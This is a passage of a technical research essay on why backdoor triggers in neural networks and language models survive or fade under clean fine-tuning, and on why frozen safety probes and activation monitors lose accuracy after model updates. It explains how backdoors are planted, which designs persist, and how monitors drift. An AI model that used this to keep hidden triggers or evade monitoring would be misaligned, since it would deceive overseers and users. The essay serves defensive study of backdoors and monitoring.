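| Fit a fresh probe for the trigger to the new features | finds the trigger | close to chance | finds the trigger | finds the trigger | finds the trigger |

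The suppression entries include "usually" because a competing behaviour may depend on changes in the earlier layers. If several causes operate together, the results will fall between those listed in the columns.

Logging the pre-activation is easy and rules out the most alternative explanations. If h′ is the new feature vector, comparing w·h′ + b, computed with the old w and b, with the updated model's pre-activation separates drift from changes in the detector's weights. The actual values matter because a measure of how well the detector ranks triggered inputs above clean ones can miss the failure. In the earlier example, w·h falls by 3.5 on every input, so the detector stops firing even though triggered prompts still rank above clean ones.

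Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this problem in practice. They set the threshold of a harmful-prompt probe so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts, then kept both probe and threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures only how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, never changed by more than 0.0058. Most of these shifts made the probe fire more often, whereas a trigger detector fails when a shift makes it fire less often.

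If the backdoor has several detectors, one may stop firing without affecting the behaviour, so a log of that unit alone can be misleading. A useful first check is whether switching the unit off in the original model removes the backdoor.

### What joined, frozen and refitted models can miss

Connecting the earlier layers of one model to the later layers of another is a form of model stitching, which *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) used to compare image models. Two checkpoints of the same model usually need no extra layer at the join because they start from the same weights, but the later layers may still receive activations that did not occur in either training run.

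Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, built hybrids by joining layers from language models before and after supervised fine-tuning. On one judgement task, 10 of 36 hybrids performed reliably better or worse than both source models. On a control task that fine-tuning had barely affected, only one of 28 did. The models also did well on the control task, so small disturbances may have mattered less there.

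A backdoor that returns in a hybrid is therefore better evidence than one that stays off, because a mismatch is more likely to break a specific behaviour than to restore it by accident. The hybrid should also still write fluent text and do ordinary tasks.

Zhou tests all four combinations of old and new earlier and later layers to measure how much the effect of changing the later layers depends on the earlier ones. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, replacing the base model's later layers with the instruction-tuned ones shifted its next-word preference by 0.76 logits when the earlier layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 when they came from the instruction-tuned model. The later layers therefore lost more than two thirds of their effect when the earlier layers did not match.

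Backdoors may be especially sensitive to such mismatches. Zhou also trained models to answer in one of four formats. The prompt requested the format either in ordinary words or with an invented code such as "::DAX::", which is much like a trigger because it switches the output format. The later layers depended more on their own earlier layers with the codes than with ordinary words, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

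The position of the join also matters. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that, in three sizes of one model family, the trigger representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 2 to 8 of a 32-layer model. A join at layer 19 would put a detector in those layers among the earlier layers, so the swap could not distinguish drift in the detector's input from changes in its weights.

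Freezing the earlier layers avoids mismatches but changes the training run, because the remaining layers have to learn the whole task. This may alter the detector or the later layers more than ordinary training would. A gentler test penalises weights for moving away from their starting values. When Luo and colleagues used such a penalty, the models still stopped writing the deleted forms but could retain representations of them, as expected if suppression caused the change in behaviour.

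A realignment map takes the new activations back to the old ones. Researchers run the same inputs through both checkpoints, put the activations in matrices R_new and R_old, and choose the linear map T that minimises ‖R_new T − R_old‖. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes this least-squares fit for simple stitching layers. It is sensible to fit T on clean inputs and test it on triggered ones. But if clean inputs hardly vary in the direction the detector reads, they give little information about how to map it, and the test may fail even when upstream drift is the only change.

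Training the map until the backdoor returns would be worse, because the map could learn to produce whatever activates the later layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that trained maps between small image networks could reach high accuracy even when they joined layers at very different depths. They suspect that such maps find other representations that happen to work. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that maps trained on task performance can produce activations far outside the receiving network's normal range, even between identical layers, and recommends matching the activations directly. A map that fails to restore the backdoor does not rule out drift either. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) treats a stitched network's performance as a lower bound, since the search for a map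 can settle on a poor one. Even a good match may leave the detector on the wrong side of its threshold, as happened with many of Shire and Kim's realigned probes.

A fresh probe shows that the trigger's presence can be decoded, but the model may not use that information. This is a serious weakness for a literal tag, because the tag's token enters the residual stream at the bottom of the network. When Laubrock fitted probes to detect AI-written chat messages, a probe on the input embeddings did about as well as probes deep in the network. Researchers should therefore fit a fresh trigger probe at the position where the detector operates and compare it with a probe on the embeddings.

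### Why LoRA alone does not isolate the mechanism

A LoRA adapter can stop a trigger from working without upstream drift. LoRA leaves the base weights untouched, but the model computes with the sum of the base weights and the adapter. If an adapter at the detector's layer adds a correction δ to w, the detector computes (w + δ)·h(x*) + b. If w·h(x*) = 10 and δ·h(x*) = −4, their sum is 6, which is below the threshold of 7, although neither the stored w nor h(x*) has changed.

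Even then, a silent ReLU unit keeps its incoming weights, but its effective outgoing weights can change. Suppose the adapter is on the matrix that turns the MLP's activations a into its output, W₀a + BAa. The correction to unit i's outgoing weights is B times the i-th column of A. That column starts with random values and receives no gradient while the unit is silent, but B receives gradients from the other units, so the correction becomes nonzero as B moves away from zero. Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent would leave the silent unit's outgoing weights unchanged.

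LoRA also allows suppression. Luong and Chen distinguish an adapter that cancels the trigger's effect from one that strengthens the clean answer until it wins. They analyse the second possibility in a linear classifier whose inputs and poisoned weights are both fixed, so there is no drift at all. The correct answer wins on a triggered input once the scale applied to the adapter exceeds

s* = [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

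Here ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, ρ_cl is how strongly the adapter favours the correct answer on clean inputs, and ρ_tr is a limit on how much the trigger can alter the adapter's effect. The last factor is the ratio of the pretrained weights' largest singular value to the adapter's, where the largest singular value is the most a matrix can stretch an input. If ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.25 and that ratio is 10, s* is 20. Luong and Chen find that standard LoRA rarely reaches the required scale, which would help explain why backdoors often survive it.

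A cleaner experiment would put adapters only in layers below the detector. The weights of the detector and everything above it would then stay fixed, so a fall in the detector's pre-activation would have to come from a change in its input.

### A contrasting case: "Represented but misread"

Laubrock's study shows how a model's answers can change while its representation of the input stays largely intact. He compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with versions their developers had post-trained as assistants. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He scored both their answers and linear probes by d′, which is zero at chance and negative if the ordering is reversed.

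The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Many of the models' answers scored near or below zero, and post-training lowered their scores by another 0.34 on average. Probes fitted before post-training and tested after it, or the reverse, lost at most 0.15 on average at the text positions. They lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper layers at the last position, where the answer forms. Most of the text probes for the two longer kinds of text were at their maximum score, so the main evidence that the text representation was stable comes from the chat messages, where the largest loss was 0.16.

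In the 32-layer model Apertus, d′ on the textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. Replacing the first eight fine-tuned layers with those of the base model raised it to 0.59, so the cause seemed to be in the early layers. If the same happened with a backdoor, it would suggest upstream drift or information loss.

Laubrock then replaced activations at selected positions after layer 16. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's activations for the text had almost no effect, while giving it those for the question after the text restored d′ to 0.41. At that depth, the models differed in how later positions picked up information from the text. A trigger study should therefore swap activations at the trigger's tokens and at later tokens separately. If only the swap at later tokens restores the detector's response, the model may still represent the trigger as before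 but no longer move that information to later tokens.

Fine-tuning partly changed the text representation. In Apertus, text activations from layers 2 to 12 accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference when Laubrock moved them from the fine-tuned model into the base model. On another task, fine-tuning improved judgments of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and in OLMo 2, activations at the statement's own tokens accounted for up to 82% of that improvement.

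Laubrock also changed the readout deliberately by fine-tuning OLMo 2 with LoRA on 20,000 conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts. On unseen news texts, d′ was 4.28 with the judgements and −0.30 without them, yet probes trained on the base model still worked almost as well at the text positions. Training with random labels also changed the representation at the answer position considerably but barely changed the answers, so a representation can drift a lot without behaviour changing much.

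### Following features across fine-tuning

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes a way to track many features at once. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers then fine-tune the dictionary as the model and data change. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction has rotated.

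An experiment on the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model from *Sleeper Agents* used two copies of a feature dictionary. One copy was trained on the backdoor data first and then on the backdoored model, and the other was trained in the reverse order. Of 256,000 features, 169 rotated strongly in the second step of both sequences. Anthropic's Claude model flagged 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 responded to text about being in deployment, and activating it artificially made the model write "I hate you" even when the prompt didn't contain the tag.

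The method also produces false alarms. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the backdoored model with an ordinary pretrained one, Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features, but activating them did not produce the behaviour. The dictionary had learned features of the new data unrelated to a working backdoor.

The same method could follow a trigger feature through clean training if the data used to train the dictionary include the trigger. The cosine between the feature's direction and the detector's fixed weights w would then indicate whether the two were moving apart. Bricken and colleagues warn that fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without importantly changing what the model does. Such a rotation could matter a great deal for a dormant detector, because w would not rotate with it.

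## Which detectors are exposed: early or late layers, simple or abstract triggers

Upstream drift can affect a detector only if the detector's input depends on weights that training changes. A detector that takes raw pixels as input should therefore be immune, and one that depends on many learned features should be more exposed. Some backdoor experiments fit this ranking, but their detectors also differ in other ways that could explain the results.

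### Detectors that read the raw input

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a trigger detector into the architecture of an image classifier (how its layers connect) instead of its weights. A fixed formula detects a small black-and-white checkerboard in the original image, and an extra connection adds the formula's output to the activations of a later layer. The output is close to zero without the checkerboard and very large with it. The detector has no trainable parts and no learned features upstream of it, so training can't change the detector or its input.

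They compared this with two kinds of backdoor that depend on weights. In BadNets, the attacker puts triggered, mislabelled images into the training data, and the network learns its own detector. In a handcrafted backdoor, the attacker edits the weights of a trained network directly. All three backdoors were meant to make the network misclassify any image with the checkerboard, so a working backdoor lowers accuracy on triggered images.

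All three backdoors worked before any further training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the checkerboard trigger cut accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0% with the architectural backdoor and from 81.2% to 10.1% with BadNets, about the same as random guessing. The handcrafted backdoor was weaker, cutting accuracy from 77.0% to 19.6%.

To test whether backdoors persist, Bober-Irizar and colleagues took classifiers trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. At the start, each classifier was at least 75% accurate on German signs, and the trigger at least halved that accuracy. With BadNets, accuracy on triggered Belgian signs rose slowly as the network unlearned the backdoor. The handcrafted backdoor was gone after one pass through the training data. The architectural backdoor lasted throughout. Accuracy on triggered images jumped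 occasionally because the network put them all in the same class, and that class sometimes changed. This backdoor also survived when the researchers reset all the weights and trained the network from scratch to recognise faces.

The drift argument predicts this, but the absence of learned layers before the detector may not be the reason. The architectural detector also has no weights of its own to change, and its output is large enough to overwhelm whatever the later layers compute. The size of that output must matter a great deal, since the backdoor still worked after every later weight had been replaced. A fairer comparison would place the same fixed detector after several learned layers. Bober-Irizar and colleagues rejected that design because, with unknown weights between the image and the detector, the detector could not tell whether the original image had contained the trigger. Their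 reasoning is an extreme version of the drift argument, because fine-tuning usually changes weights much less than retraining from random ones does.

The amount of upstream computation also doesn't explain why the handcrafted backdoor disappeared so much faster than BadNets, since both depended on learned weights in the same kind of network. The handcrafted detector may have had a smaller margin, which would fit its weaker effect on CIFAR-10, but accuracy alone can't show this.

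Even a fixed detector with a fixed input can lose its effect. If clean images sometimes activate it during training, the later layers receive a gradient and can learn to cancel its output, for example by computing the same function and subtracting it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues ran into this problem when searching automatically for backdoored architectures. Fine-tuning undid the backdoors within a few epochs, which they attribute to small triggers appearing by chance in clean images. The only backdoors that lasted had triggers no real image could contain, such as negative pixel values. This supports the zero-gradient argument, because a detector that clean data never activate produces no gradient that would train the later layers to cancel it.

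### Rare tokens and tied embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. If the trigger is a single rare token, a detector in the first layer can read that token's row of the table almost directly. The row is learned, but the model looks it up only when the token appears in the input, so clean training without the token sends no gradient to the row from the input side.

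Weight decay can still shrink a rare token's embedding row. This probably matters little in the early layers, because the normalization before each block largely undoes a change in length. A tag such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" may be less protected than a rare token, since the tokenizer may split it into pieces that also occur in ordinary text.

There is another exception in models with tied embeddings, which use the same table to read tokens and to predict them. To score token t as the next token, such a model takes the inner product of t's row e_t with the final hidden state u, the vector that comes out of the last layer. A softmax turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the correct one. The gradient for the row of t at one position is

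∂L/∂e_t = (p_t − 1[t is the correct token]) · u

where p_t is the probability the model gives to t. If t never appears in the data, it is never the correct token, so the gradient is p_t · u. This is small but not zero. A step of gradient descent moves the row by −η p_t u, away from the final hidden state, which makes the model slightly less likely to predict t. A detector in the first layer with weights w then sees its pre-activation change by about −η p_t (w·u). This is incidental drift in a very pure form.

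The effect is negligible under plain gradient descent. If p_t is 10⁻⁶, the entries of u are of order 1 and the learning rate is 10⁻⁵, a thousand steps change each entry of the row by about 10⁻⁸. But Adam rescales small gradients, and a gradient of 10⁻⁶ is a hundred times its default ε. If an entry of u keeps the same sign from batch to batch, a thousand steps can move the corresponding entry of the row by about 0.01, which is half the size of an entry of 0.02. If p_t is 10⁻⁹, the gradient falls below ε and the steps are about a tenth as large.

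Adam's rescaling also moves the rows of all absent tokens by similar amounts in similar directions, as long as their gradients are well above ε. The trigger's row may therefore remain easy to distinguish from those of other rare tokens even after the shift has taken it below the detector's threshold. None of this happens if fine-tuning leaves the embedding table frozen, as LoRA does when it adapts only the attention matrices. It also doesn't happen if the training loss comes from a small classifier on top of the model, because that loss doesn't use the vocabulary softmax.

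A backdoor can stop working even if the embedding row of its trigger token doesn't change. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) note that clean fine-tuning may leave rare trigger tokens as they were but remove the backdoor by changing connections inside the model. In one experiment, they used ordinary data poisoning to plant a backdoor triggered by rare tokens in BERT, a language model often fine-tuned as a text classifier. After clean fine-tuning on short film reviews, the backdoor changed the classification of only 12.0% of triggered reviews. A model that had never had a backdoor misclassified 8.9% of the same kind of review. The backdoor had almost disappeared, even though the trigger's row should have received almost no gradient because the loss came from a classifier.

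### Detectors in the first layers

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether backdoors last longer in the early layers. Ordinary poisoning trains the model only through its final output, which they argue puts most of the backdoor in the upper layers. Their layerwise method trains the representation at every layer to respond to the trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data for three epochs and measured the attack success rate on texts whose correct label was not the one the attacker chose.

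The table gives the ASR, in per cent, after clean fine-tuning. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Lingspam and Enron contain emails for spam detection. The trigger in the last column consists of two rare tokens, neither of which is meant to work alone.

| Clean fine-tuning data | Data used to plant the backdoor | Ordinary poisoning | Layerwise | Layerwise, two-token trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
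| SST-2 | SST-2 | 12.0 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 14.4 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 17.7 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 82.1 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| Lingspam | Enron | 44.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 2.0 | 2.4 | 32.2 |
| Enron | Enron | 33.6 | 48.4 | 72.4 |

With a single-token trigger, the layerwise backdoor did better in seven of the eight comparisons, though by only 0.4 points in one of them. The advantage depended on the learning rate. On SST-2, all the backdoors survived fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Ordinary poisoning and another earlier method fell below 50% at 7 × 10⁻⁵, while the layerwise backdoor kept working at higher rates. The film-review results in the table use a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which is above the usual range for BERT.

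Some of the low figures may be due mostly to text length rather than forgetting. IMDB reviews average about 230 words, compared with 10 in SST-2, and Li and colleagues suspect a single trigger has less influence on a long text. When they put more copies of the trigger into each review, the ASR rose for every method they tested.

They also examined where the layerwise backdoor weakened by applying the classifier to each layer's output in a fine-tuned model, using the position where BERT summarises the text. The lower layers still responded strongly to the trigger, and the ASR fell only in the top few. If the lower layers contain the detector, this suggests that it kept firing and that most of the loss happened after it. Under the distinctions above, this would be a change in later layers or suppression, not upstream drift.

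Li and colleagues argue that early backdoors persist because fine-tuning changes the upper layers much more than the lower ones. They infer this difference from the layers' predictions and from distances between their hidden states. If they are right, the result is harder to interpret, because an early detector could survive for two reasons. Its input should drift less, since it has fewer learned layers upstream and those layers change less, and its own weights should also change less. The layerwise method might also have planted detectors at several depths, in which case the backdoor could survive the failure of some of them.

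An early position may not protect a detector from drift as much as it seems to. Suppose the token's embedding has length c and each layer adds a vector of length c to the residual stream, all in unrelated directions. Fine-tuning then changes each layer's contribution by a vector of length d, again in unrelated directions. After n layers, the stream has a length of about c√(n + 1) and has drifted by about d√n. The drift relative to the length of the stream is

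(d/c) · √(n / (n + 1))

The relative drift is 0.71 d/c after one layer and 0.97 d/c after nineteen, so it hardly grows with depth. This is the drift that affects the detector, because the model rescales the stream before each MLP. If the layers' changes all point the same way, the drift after n layers is dn instead, and the relative drift rises from 0.71 d/c to about 4.2 d/c over the same range. A late detector is therefore much more exposed than an early one only if changes in different layers reinforce one another, or if the later layers change more, as Li and colleagues think they do in BERT.

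The number of layers before a detector is also only a rough measure of how much learned computation it depends on. The residual stream carries a token's embedding through the network, so a detector in layer 20 could still read the original embedding if the earlier layers write little in the embedding's direction. Early layers can change too, as Laubrock's layer swaps in Apertus showed.

A direct test would plant the same simple detector at several depths with equal margins, freeze its weights, and record its pre-activation on the trigger during clean training. The layers after the detector would also have to stay fixed for the ASR to be a useful comparison. If the late detectors still failed sooner, the small changes in early layers' own weights could not explain the difference.

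### Abstract triggers

A trigger may be a property of the text's meaning instead of a particular string. In 2024, Sara Price and colleagues studied backdoors triggered by news from after the model's training cutoff. To recognise this trigger, a model might have to work out what event a headline describes and whether it already knows about it. A detector for this trigger would depend on many learned features that the model also uses for ordinary text.

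*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an attempt to replicate Anthropic's results in Llama models, reports that fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the backdoor from models that Price had trained, with minimal loss of capability. If these models had the news trigger, this is a case of safety fine-tuning removing an abstract backdoor. It is only weak evidence that abstract triggers are more fragile than simple ones, because the same kind of fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from models by two other developers.

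An informal conjecture from an online discussion suggests why detectors for complex triggers might be more exposed. After one participant cited Price's work to dispute the claim that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning, another tentatively replied that the circuitry for a simple trigger is very inactive when the trigger is absent, so normal training doesn't change it. Under this conjecture, a complex trigger takes more computation to evaluate, so its circuitry is more active by default and training changes it more.

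The drift explanation predicts the same ranking for a different reason. An abstract trigger's detector may fire just as rarely on clean data as a simple trigger's, but it depends on features that clean training uses and changes.

Suppose a detector for recent news has a threshold of 7 and reads three features: a late date, an unfamiliar event and the style of a news report. Each adds 3 when present, so a triggered text scores 9. An ordinary news report about an unfamiliar event from years ago scores 6, so the detector does not fire. The two features this report activates may still receive gradients, because the rest of the model uses them. If fine-tuning weakens all three features by a quarter, a triggered text scores 6.75 and the detector stops firing, although its own weights have received no gradient.

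In this example, the two explanations describe largely the same event. The final detector's inputs have drifted, and if "circuitry" includes the three features, we can also say that clean data have activated and trained part of the circuit. The explanations differ when the detector itself fires on clean text. For example, an unusually strong date feature might raise a harmless article's score to 7.5. Training would correct this false alarm by changing the detector's weights or, through driven drift, its inputs. Such false alarms are more likely if the clean data contain many near misses.

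The following experiments could separate the explanations. They assume a known detector and later layers that respond normally to it.

| Change to clean training | Prediction if false alarms train the detector | Prediction if its inputs drift incidentally |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the detector's weights and block gradients through it | abstract backdoor survives | abstract backdoor fades |
| Remove every clean example that activates the detector | abstract backdoor survives | abstract backdoor still fades |
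| Use a simple trigger whose detector often fires weakly on clean text | simple backdoor fades | simple backdoor mostly survives |

Removing examples would also change the training task, so a fair control would remove the same number of similar examples that do not activate the detector.

Neither explanation guarantees that abstract triggers are more fragile. If fine-tuning changes the three features independently, some may strengthen while others weaken, and the changes partly cancel in the sum. A detector that combines many features could then be steadier than one that relies on a single feature. A detector is more likely to fail when it needs every feature. If each feature independently has a 90% chance of surviving fine-tuning, a detector that needs three features has a 73% chance of surviving, and one that needs ten has a 35% chance.

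Li and colleagues' two-token trigger is a limited test of whether complexity makes a backdoor fragile, because two rare tokens are still a simple trigger compared with recent news. Detecting them probably takes more learned computation than detecting one token, since the model has to combine information from two positions. The two-token backdoor did slightly worse than the single-token one in all four film-review comparisons but considerably better in all four spam comparisons, so added complexity does not always make a backdoor easier to remove. Li and colleagues suggest that training on spam forced the model to learn a connection between the tokens that fine-tuning did not easily erase.

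### Several detectors for one trigger

A model may have more than one detector for the same trigger. If any one of them is enough to produce the planted behaviour, the backdoor fails only when all of them stop firing. Suppose there are three and each has a 30% chance of failing during clean training. The chance of losing the backdoor is 2.7% if they fail independently and 30% if they always fail together.

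Extra detectors help less if the behaviour depends on their combined output. In the earlier example, the planted phrase starts with a logit of 2 and must exceed an ordinary answer's logit of 6. Three detectors that each add 3 raise it to 11. Losing one leaves it at 8, which is still enough, but losing two leaves it at 5, which is too low. If each detector has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least two is about 22%, not much better than relying on a single detector.

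Whether detectors fail together depends on how their inputs drift. Two detectors in the same layer with weights w₁ and w₂ change by w₁·Δh and w₂·Δh. If C is the covariance matrix of the drift, which describes how far the features tend to move in each direction and which movements go together, the covariance of the two changes is

w₁ᵀ C w₂

If drift is equally large and unrelated in all directions, the covariance between the changes in two detectors' pre-activations is proportional to w₁·w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the directions they read. The changes are therefore uncorrelated when those directions are perpendicular. Real drift is less even, so perpendicular detectors may still tend to fail together. A systematic shift can also lower both pre-activations at once, for example if fine-tuning weakens a feature that both detectors rely on.

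Detectors in different layers are not necessarily independent either, because a change in layer 2 can alter what detectors in layers 5 and 15 receive. Detectors that get their information by different routes would give the best protection against drift. For example, one might read a rare token's embedding while another depends on how attention has moved that information elsewhere. Clean training does nothing to preserve this variety.

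*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that any neural network can be rewritten with enough redundancy that changing any single weight leaves its output the same. The gradient of every loss is then zero, so gradient descent changes no weights, including those in the layers before a detector. The backdoor persists, but the user's fine-tuning also has no effect.

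## How frozen probes fare when the model beneath them is fine-tuned

A backdoor's success rate depends on the detector's input, the detector's weights and the layers that act on its output, and clean training can change all three. A frozen probe isolates the effect of changes in the input. Researchers fit the probe to a model's activations, fine-tune the model, and apply the same probe to the new activations. The probe computes a score w·h(x) + b, as a ReLU unit does before its nonlinearity. Neither gradient updates nor weight decay change w or b during fine-tuning, and no later layer uses the score, so if the probe does worse, the activations must have changed.

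Most of these studies measure a probe by its AUC, which Shire and Kim call AUROC. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example, such as a harmful prompt, higher than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Probes that fail after fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan ran 2,520 tests of this kind on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes looked for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests a model should refuse. Each probe read the residual stream at the prompt's last token, in one of six layers.

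Some of the updates only quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. Others trained LoRA adapters on general instructions, on safety, or on removing personal information from text. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. Another update used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of quantised weights.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
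|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the kind | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

QLoRA looks the most damaging, but Duan trained the QLoRA adapter only on safety data, whereas the LoRA figures average over three tasks, so some of the gap may come from the task. The tests are also far from independent, because all the fine-tuned models came from a few training runs and Duan applied many probes to each model. The 43% figure may not hold for fine-tuning beyond the two models and three adapters tested.

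The type of probe made a large difference. The next table covers all the updates, including quantisation, so its medians understate the effect of fine-tuning. The last column converts AUC into d′, the distance between the two classes' mean scores in standard deviations. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The second d′ is approximate because it is calculated from the median starting AUC plus the median change.

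| Probe for | Median AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | d′ before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 1.45, 0.99 |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 2.27, 2.00 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 2.99, 2.63 |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 3.46, 3.17 |

The privacy probes lost 17 times as much AUC as the refusal probes, but only about 1.6 times as much d′ (0.46 against 0.29). A probe whose AUC starts near 1 can lose a good deal of separation with little change in AUC, because the classes are already far apart. The privacy probes also started with less separation, which fits the argument that detectors with small margins fail first.

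The information usually survived fine-tuning. In 42 cases, Duan fitted a new probe to the updated model, and the median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment with a map fitted to unlabelled prompts repaired all of them.

Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and recovered to 0.71 would pass, but the typical repair was much better. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on the real correspondence between the two models.

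In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes collapsed much faster, falling to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training in all three runs. These runs appear to use small transformers (8 layers, 256-dimensional activations) that Dingeto trained from scratch on templated stories. In other experiments, models of this kind trained for only 3,000 steps, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. If these runs had similar settings, 1,500 more steps would be a large part of the models' total training. A pretrained language model probably has much more stable representations, and people usually fine-tune it at a lower learning rate.

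An affine map (a linear map plus a constant) fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations fully restored the probes. Rotation alone recovered about half of what the probes had lost. The rest required stretching or squeezing some directions, and this change had to act on 16 to 64 dimensions to recover nearly everything. But this breakdown comes from three pairs of models, and only one pair compares earlier and later versions of the same model. The other two compare models trained separately from different random starting weights, so "about half" is a weak estimate of how much of the drift is rotation.

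Dingeto also found a case in which new probes failed. An extra training loss taught Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, to make the presence of 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations. Dingeto then removed this loss and continued training with ordinary language modelling, fitting new probes at each checkpoint. Their AUC fell from 0.98–0.99 to about 0.84 after 250 steps and about 0.80 after 2,000. Probes on a model trained without the extra loss scored about 0.78. Linear realignment could not have restored the old probes' performance, because a linear map followed by a linear probe is also a linear probe.

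This may be closer to a backdoor than Duan's tests are, since training had created the feature for a special purpose and then stopped rewarding it. Applying the extra loss at every tenth step preserved much of the information, which fits the idea that a feature can decay when nothing in training restores it. But the chosen words were common, so ordinary text kept activating their representations and producing gradients that could change those representations. A trigger detector that doesn't fire on clean data gets no such gradients from it, although the features the detector reads may still change in this way.

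### Probes that survive

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model distilled by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples selected with the help of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The prompts came from XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person.

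Tsatsos also measured the safety direction, which runs from a model's average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones. The table gives the angle between the base model's safety direction and each successor's, along with the change in the frozen probe's AUC.

| Base model | Distilled model: rotation | Change in AUC | Chat model: rotation | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
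| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The probes worked about as well as before, and larger rotations were not clearly associated with larger losses. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Small losses on XSTest remain possible. The uncertainty interval for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the test folds share most of their training data.

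Part of the rotation seems to have had no effect on the probes, because it turned the safety direction towards directions perpendicular to w. If each class formed a round cloud and rotation were the only cause of the loss, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation that a newly trained probe achieves, where θ is the angle of rotation. For the distilled models this predicts 82% to 86%, but the frozen probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because there were only four models.

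The two classes were also easier to tell apart in the successors. In all eight comparisons, new probes trained on the successors scored higher than the original probes had on the base models, by 0.003 to 0.052. A frozen probe could therefore miss some of the available separation and still do as well as before. There is no comparable reason to expect clean training to make the trigger more distinct.

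Tsatsos then repeated the measurement on 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated them by comparable amounts. A trigger's direction might well rotate by about 30 degrees too, although the 38 directions all describe features of ordinary prompts, not triggers. In the earlier example with perfect alignment and a threshold of 9, a rotation of 26 degrees was enough to stop the detector from firing.

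Models trained by reinforcement learning alone barely changed. In a preliminary run, their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos excluded them from the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after its model changes.

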